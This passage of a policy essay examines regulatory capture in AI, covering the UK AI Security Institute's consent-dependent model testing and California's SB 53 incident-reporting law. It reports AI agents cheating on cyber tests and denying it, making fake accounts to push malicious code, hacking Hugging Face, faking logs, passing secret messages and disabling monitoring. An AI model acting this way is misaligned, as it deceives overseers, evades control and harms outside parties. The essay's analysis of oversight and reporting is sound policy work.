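Although NISA was captured and had a friendly relationship with TEPCO, it lacked crucial information about the plant until just before the disaster. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, most of which stood about 10 metres above the sea. It gave NISA that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. A friendly relationship had similarly failed to bring out important information at the French chemical plant that Etienne studied.

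A tougher regulator might still have failed to prevent the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled, with one of four judges dissenting, that the government was not liable to residents who had fled. The court reasoned that the tsunami was so much larger than predicted that a sea wall designed for the predicted one would probably not have kept the water out. But the ruling dealt with legal responsibility for one decision, and a regulator could have reduced the damage in other ways, such as by requiring watertight rooms or backup power on higher ground. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new authority outside the ministry.

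### Giving outsiders a seat

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the friendly contact between regulators and firms but still catch officials who abuse it. They proposed tripartism, which adds a third party such as a consumer, environmental or workers' group. The group would see all the information the regulator has, sit in on its negotiations with the firm, and have the same power as the regulator to take the firm to court. A firm that had won over an inspector would then have to win over the group too.

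The group does not need to attend everything. Australia's consumer federation could afford to join only about 50 of the committees that write product standards at any one time. It sometimes declined a seat and asked for the drafts and minutes instead. Members of those committees still had a reason to take consumers into account, because the federation might turn up later and cause trouble.

Somebody has to choose the interest group, and a captured regulator would be tempted to choose a compliant one. *Tripartism* discusses letting political parties campaign on which groups to include, or giving every citizen a voucher to assign to a group. It also acknowledges that critics of an American version, in which agencies negotiated rules with selected interests, called it a closed shop. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects more broadly that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly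 interest groups exert influence. A group that takes part for years may come to share the other participants' outlook, or may use its position to pursue its own campaigns.

Giving the group full access could also reduce the information the regulator receives. In the earlier example, the firm kept silent about a fault in its plant if it thought the chance of the information leaking was above one in eight, or 12.5%. If it puts the regulator's chance of leaking at 5% and the group's at 10%, the combined chance is 14.5%, so it keeps silent. A duty of secrecy would reduce this problem, but it would also prevent the group from telling the public what it had found.

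Tripartism can expose a regulator that ignores what it knows, but it helps less when a firm has not told the regulator about a risk. At Southwest, a passenger group reading the file would have seen that aircraft overdue for inspection were still flying, and could have gone to court within days, whereas the two dissenting inspectors had to find a sympathetic committee in Congress. At Fukushima, a group with access only to NISA's files would not have found the 15.7-metre estimate before NISA did.

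Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical, but agencies have tried milder versions of their proposal. The Tobin Project, the research group behind Carpenter and Moss's book, lists existing defences against capture, including consumer programmes attached to regulators and comments by state officials on federal rules.

### Two opposite charges in AI policy

Critics accuse AI companies of capturing policy both by keeping rules weak and by welcoming rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow, though the two charges seem to contradict each other. The second charge resembles the information game, where a firm may gain from a rule that costs its competitors more.

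An early study by Kevin Wei and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), mainly supports the first charge. They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, who worried most about capture leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, that is, by shaping which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

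These numbers show which kinds of influence experts noticed, not how much each kind changed policy. An official might discuss the risks a company emphasises because the company persuaded her or because the risks are serious. The study therefore identifies where capture could happen but doesn't provide the evidence of a policy shift that Carpenter and Moss require.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, take the first charge further, arguing that companies can use safety work itself, such as model evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This could well happen, since regulators learn most of what they know about testing these models from the people who build them. But the same evaluations may also find real dangers. Before dismissing a company's tests as a way to avoid regulation, a regulator would have to check whether they ever lead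 the company to delay or change a product.

The second charge comes mostly from people who are sceptical of new AI laws. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that rules written for a specific technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it. Each of those companies gains a lot from a favourable rule, while the burden on everyone else is spread too thinly to provoke much resistance. Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws that no AI company wrote, such as those on fraud and negligence. The drawback for safety is that those laws usually apply after someone has been hurt.

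*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that companies could capture a central AI regulator even without corruption. But it also observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones, so the charge that they seek new rules to keep rivals out is less certain than its supporters suggest.

The two charges are compatible, because a company can support a licence that would burden start-ups and oppose liability that would burden itself. But they imply different things about particular rules. If a large developer supports a rule, one can check whether it would cost smaller rivals more in proportion to their size. A rule that applies only to the few companies training the most expensive models can hardly be a barrier to a start-up that doesn't train such models. If the developer opposes a rule, one can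 check whether the final version dropped the parts it objected to, and whether officials had a better reason for dropping them. These checks require drafts, meeting records and cost figures for specific laws, which general interviews about influence cannot supply.

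## Government testing of AI models that depends on the developer's consent

The developer of an AI model decides whether government testers get access to it. Outsiders therefore have less evidence of a company's influence on testing than of its influence on a law, where they can compare drafts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to demand a model, and the binding laws in the EU and California don't give it any. It still had wide access until September 2026, when Anthropic released a model without giving it to the institute and the US government reportedly asked two companies to hold others back.

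### What the testers receive

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release, according to its own record of its work. That April it agreed with the US to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of the year, the two governments' institutes had published joint evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can't approve or ban anything. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of a model and set it difficult tasks. They pass the findings to the developer, which can then strengthen its safeguards before a wider release. The restrictions include classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*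 (2026) explains that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch with the cyber classifiers off, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

US developers may give their own government up to 30 days with a model, but they can offer AISI as little time as they like. A hurried test can understate what a model can do. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks in April 2026, it found that performance was still improving at the test's limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

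AISI publishes many of its results, but it is unclear whether a developer can delay or veto publication. Its December 2026 report on monitoring included a model code-named DERWENT without naming its developer, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

The American arrangements are more secretive. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing whether models can find software flaws or support sophisticated cyberattacks (Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026)). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly commented jointly on a draft. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The government has not published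 the framework, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has complained that outsiders would not know if testers found something harmful.

In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at the top companies said they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps" and partly to get defensive tools to security teams faster. The prospect of harsher steps resembles the regulator's commitment in the information game, where firms talk to the regulator because they expect a rule either way.

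### What a customer cannot find out

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable went on general release, while only vetted organisations could use Mythos. AISI could therefore have studied much of the model's behaviour as an ordinary customer, but would have needed special access to test Mythos.

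The institute might be able to get some of its findings by testing models already on sale. In July, for example, it reported that all five leading models it had put through cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs each, had cheated. When asked, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). A tester could look for cheating in a model already on sale, as long as its filters did not block the task.

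The filters do interfere with testing on dangerous tasks. If Fable declines to write an exploit, a customer learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the underlying model could have written it. This matters because safeguards can fail. Before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules (Quartz). Days later the US government restricted both models over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow and non-universal.

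Testers also benefit from reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, which developers may not show in full to customers. But in AISI's cheating study, models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing.

Testing before release can miss worrying behaviour even when the tester has full access to the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's admission that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. Short tests could not easily reproduce long tasks on networked computers. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary but that control has to rest mainly on staged release and continued monitoring. A government tester given a copy of the model for two weeks would miss the same behaviour and would probably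 know less about where to look.

### How access became Washington's business

The jailbreak order of June 2026 was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone on 12 June. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said that day that some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 and that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad.

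OpenAI came under similar pressure that month, when two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In July CNBC reported that both companies' lists of partners for their restricted models would need explicit government approval. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part was voluntary.

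Both developers wanted a fixed review process instead of case-by-case handling (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). By September they also had reason to doubt that complying with Washington's requests was voluntary.

### September and October 2026

On about 8 September, a week after Mythos 5.1 launched, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement, as it had in June, that it was working with the government to widen access beyond US organisations (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company declined to comment further. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

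Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells the Financial Times story, reports that some officials in Whitehall suspected the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model from Britain, but nobody confirmed this. A British government source said national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

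On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed the request to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", ITPro reported. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately replied. British officials played down the effect, but the request was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week proposing that AISI take a leading role in international AI safety (Business Standard).

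The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on that report either, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

AISI has since tested both companies' newest models. OpenAI said AISI had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the cyber safeguards were off. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI also had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards.

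| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not, at Washington's request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |

### Refusal or instruction

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to nobody abroad, which doesn't fit well with a wish to avoid scrutiny. A company with that aim has reason to shut out the body that scrutinises it while serving everyone else. On 9 September, as the story spread, Anthropic's head of public sector business told a conference that the company wanted the "five eye community", an intelligence partnership that includes Britain, to have all its tools (FedScoop).

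The US official's remark is the best evidence that Anthropic was following an instruction. If the policy covered every new frontier model, it covered Mythos 5.1. But the official was anonymous and was speaking three weeks later about different models. AISI also had access to GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks, so the US government was not keeping every new model from the UK until release. That access would still fit the policy if US testers had finished with Astra in time.

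Anthropic may also have held back without being asked. It had lost two products for weeks in June, and giving the next one to a foreign government first might have seemed reckless. To officials in London, this would look the same as obeying an instruction, and even officials in Washington might not know which had happened.

Anthropic may also have left AISI out in retaliation for an embarrassing report on Mythos 5, which AISI had published later in the summer. Anthropic had objected that the report's test conditions were not representative. Retaliation would fit the timing, but it would not explain why every other foreign organisation also went without the model, or why AISI got Mythos 5.2 after publishing a second critical report. It seems the least likely of these explanations, though none is confirmed because Anthropic has not publicly given its reasons.

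If the firm itself refused access, Parliament could respond with a law requiring it. But if the US government had told the firm to wait, such a law would leave the firm unable to satisfy both governments, and Britain would do better to negotiate with Washington. The return of access after the reported reversal suggests that Washington was the main obstacle for the models launched on 22 September, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos 5.1.

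### What AISI missed

The value of the missing tests depends on what earlier access had produced, and on whether AISI could have learned the same things later.

The April findings on Mythos Preview needed Anthropic's consent, because only about 50 organisations had access to the model (The Decoder). By May it had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's forecast that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete would double every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports.

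AISI made its most alarming finding about Mythos 5 after the model's release in June. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts on cyber ranges with the providers' classifiers off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 wrongly treated two unconnected software developers as targets. It created fake accounts, submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix and used a second fake account to vouch for it. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). In its published reasoning, Mythos 5 concluded that the website it was using was probably real, but it continued.

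So the institute could have learned much of this after release, provided the developer still gave it the restricted model with the filters off. Testing before release adds a chance to fix problems before customers get the model and gives a government time to warn people. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building and expected to withstand every model released in 2026. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to urge organisations to take vulnerable systems offline. It cautioned that the test did not show a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn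 of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

But AISI published that result about two weeks after the model's release, and its results on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after that model's release. The public got no early warning in either case, though the government and OpenAI may have learned something beforehand.

Britain lost an independent measure of the unrestricted Mythos 5.1 for at most two or three months, until AISI tested its successor, Mythos 5.2. The successor is stronger, scoring 76.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the later test probably covered most of what the earlier one would have found. Nobody has pointed to a danger that went unnoticed in the meantime. US bodies had Mythos 5.1 and may have told their British counterparts what they found. A longer exclusion would have done more harm, particularly to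 people outside government. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that the US government alone would review frontier AI, and the US testing framework is secret.

### Whether dependence softens the findings

A tester that relies on consent has a reason to go easy on developers. Suppose AISI puts the value of publishing a damaging finding at 2 and the value of seeing that developer's next model at 10. It would do better to stay quiet if publishing raised the chance of exclusion by more than 20 percentage points, even without any threat from the developer. This resembles the dependence on a firm's information that Agrell and Gautier describe.

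AISI's 2026 publications are mostly evidence against this. On 28 September, six days after the launches at the centre of the dispute, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Astra did so in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

On 23 October, AISI published a second investigation of Mythos 5, even though its access to Anthropic's next model was presumably at stake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July incident in simulation. They found that the model frequently attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people, and they found similar results in other companies' models. AISI and Anthropic also disagreed publicly about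 whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). AISI could have stayed out of that argument to protect its access.

The September and October studies are stronger evidence of AISI's independence than the first report on the July incident, because AISI chose to do them. In that incident, Mythos 5 had approached real people from AISI's own systems, so the institute could hardly have kept quiet about it.

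There are faint signs that the government is soft on developers. When AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, the government's announcement referred to "huge strides" in safeguards and to working constructively with companies. It also said in the same paragraph that testers could get round every system's safeguards in some way (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The progress was real, since the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations. The report made no policy recommendations, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted, but a government research body might avoid those for reasons unrelated to access. The Cabinet Office's mild reaction to losing Mythos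 5.1 suggests that dependence on developers affects how government departments talk about them more than it affects what AISI's researchers report.

Published criticism can't settle the matter, because a finding that AISI dropped or toned down would leave no public trace. Developers can also respond to a bad result less drastically than by withdrawing access, playing it down by questioning the test conditions. After the July incident, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested their models with safety features reduced or removed, and OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect normal use (*Inteligența artificială a fost prinsă cu escrocherii*). That was true, but AISI had turned the filters off to find out what the models would do without them. OpenAI also said it would keep working with evaluators, and it has done so.

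## Legal reporting duties for AI developers and the dispute over OpenAI's incidents

Developers can legally withhold models from the UK's AI Security Institute, but California has required them to report certain risks and incidents to the state since January 2026, under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law was first seriously tested that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The state office that receives incident reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

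### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because the Act defines frontier models by computing power rather than ability, a dangerous model trained with less would fall outside it. The legislature acknowledged that it might need another law for such models.

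A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about that, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The company must follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

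Developers send other information confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the public cannot obtain incident reports through a records request, but the state can share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

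Much depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. The Act lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

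A "catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

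Three of the four definitions therefore require actual harm, and only the one about deception covers near misses. If an AI agent escapes from a test and reaches a hospital's computers but does no damage, its developer does not have to report the incident unless the agent deceived the developer in the process.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The Act keeps a developer's report from the public, but it has no equivalent of the leniency that the FAA promises pilots in return for reporting.

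SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

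The state needs such tips because it has few other ways to check whether developers comply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

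The Act's defenders would answer that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government gains the means to verify it. The report accepts that California still has to build its capacity to assess that evidence and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, which suggests that few people know this field well.

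### Laws in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in 2025. As signed, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A shorter deadline doesn't help when a company overlooks an incident or decides not to report it, but an auditor can still find it.

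California has moved part of the way towards audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other a state register of auditors with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). These laws set rules for auditors but do not oblige every frontier developer to hire one. Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

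The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers to demand information and access to models. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Such a penalty could discourage the narrow answers that firms tend to give when forced to respond, but officials still have to find out that an answer was incomplete.

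### Models that never leave the company

Most of these duties begin when a company releases a model. In California, a developer publishes its risk assessments when it deploys a model, but the Act's definition of deployment excludes using the model internally or giving it to an outsider mainly for testing. The EU's law applies to models on the European market and largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches that market.

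Models can do damage earlier than that. Developers run their newest models internally for weeks or months, often with reduced safeguards, to find out what the models can do. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the Hugging Face incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

SB 53 covers internal models to some extent. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. The quarterly summaries are about internal use, and the incident rules also apply to internal models. In each case, though, the state relies on the developer's own judgement of what has happened.

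Suppose an internal model switches off a monitoring tool for an hour, and nobody outside the company notices. The company must report this if the model used deception and the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its engineers conclude, perhaps correctly, that the risk has not materially increased, so the company reports nothing and the Office of Emergency Services has no reason to ask. To argue that the company should have reported the episode, the Office would need the model's activity logs, the purpose of the task and an estimate of the computing power used in training, all of which the company holds. SB 53 requires the Office to review the reports it receives but gives it no power to inspect a developer's records.

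The attorney general and other states can issue subpoenas under more general laws. Alabama's attorney general, for example, ordered OpenAI to produce documents under a law against deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). But someone has to suspect a problem before a state issues a subpoena. In a September letter to Congress, California and a bipartisan group of other states asked for federal investigators with direct access to AI companies' books and records, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) and the earlier announcements published with it.

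The reporting deadline has a related weakness. It runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will discover less and have less to report. OpenAI admitted after the summer that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. These gaps in monitoring need not have been deliberate, but they leave a regulator as uninformed as strategic ignorance would.

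To address part of this problem, OpenAI asked California on 22 August to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal, which slightly overstates the change because the bill OpenAI's leaders opposed in 2024 was SB 1047, a tougher predecessor that Newsom vetoed. In 2025 the company asked Newsom to align state rules with federal and international ones, in a letter that did not mention SB 53.

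Compulsory monitoring would give developers fewer excuses for not knowing about incidents. It would help the state only if developers also had to report what they found, including incidents in which nobody was hurt.

### Who disclosed what

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, and for several weeks most of what the public learned came from the two companies.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What became public |
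|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own agents had done it |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A longer account of the breach and of new safeguards |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research | An outside investigation of the agents' behaviour |
| Late September | OpenAI | Its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of two US government agencies |
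| Early October | OpenAI | Agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| 16 November | State of California | OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control |

OpenAI acknowledged the July attack fairly quickly. Hugging Face's reconstruction dates the agents' activity to between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced the attack 12 days after the activity began. That would have met SB 53's deadline even if the company had known from the first day. But Hugging Face had already detected and publicly disclosed the intrusion, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret.

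OpenAI's later disclosures are better evidence of openness, because some concerned events that few outsiders could have detected. The company said on 1 October that it was continuing a broader review of what its models had done and had notified the affected organisations (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). However, Reuters, rather than OpenAI, first revealed the company's link to an incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

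Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models got into outside systems without permission. Some of the difference between companies in reported incidents may come from how hard each has looked for them.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI gave access to two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Their report established facts that OpenAI might have found awkward to publish alone. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.

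The investigators worked within limits that OpenAI set. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, who thought the investigators had done a good job but had said nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

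The investigators had agreed to examine only the agents' behaviour, leaving out what OpenAI noticed in May and what it did next. A regulator deciding whether the company had been careless would mostly want to know those things. These limits don't make the findings wrong, and they may have made the investigation easier to complete in a few weeks.

### Did OpenAI have to report?

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the Office later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

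Snow was clearly right on three of the four definitions. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

The definition about deception is harder to dismiss. Agents that fake their activity logs are arguably deceiving their developer to avoid its monitoring. The exemption for evaluations may not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls. The company could reply that a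 model trying to cheat on a test and taking five datasets falls far short of killing 50 people.

I think the attack was a borderline case and the Office decided it early. Snow spoke roughly two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. Unless OpenAI had privately told the Office about the logs, officials had to apply the definition without the facts most relevant to it. SB 53 lets anyone report an incident to the Office, but a member of the public would have known even less.

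The August statement did not settle the same question for later incidents. The agents that could disable monitoring were in use inside OpenAI, which makes the exemption for tests harder to invoke. California also alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Whether either case met the definition depends on how the agents behaved and how dangerous that was, and the public accounts do not give enough detail to tell.

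State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so because he wrote the bill and is running for Congress. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have caught the weak monitoring before July, though nobody can show that they would have.

### California's lawsuit

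California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. OpenAI said the next day that it looked forward to providing information. California sued the company on 16 November. No court has tested the state's allegations.

The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and do not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

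Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. KPBS reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

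IBTimes UK reports that the complaint compares the 80 with 27 loss-of-control incidents OpenAI had disclosed by the time of the lawsuit. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them.

A loss of control during a test may mean only that an agent reached a website it should not have, with no harm to anyone, so the 80 losses of control cannot be counted as 80 cyberattacks. Bonta's press release blurs this distinction by calling the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". OpenAI may also have held back some cases because it was still investigating them, and no law required it to publish each one. These explanations do less to defend its answers to the attorney general, whose request for the details was legally binding.

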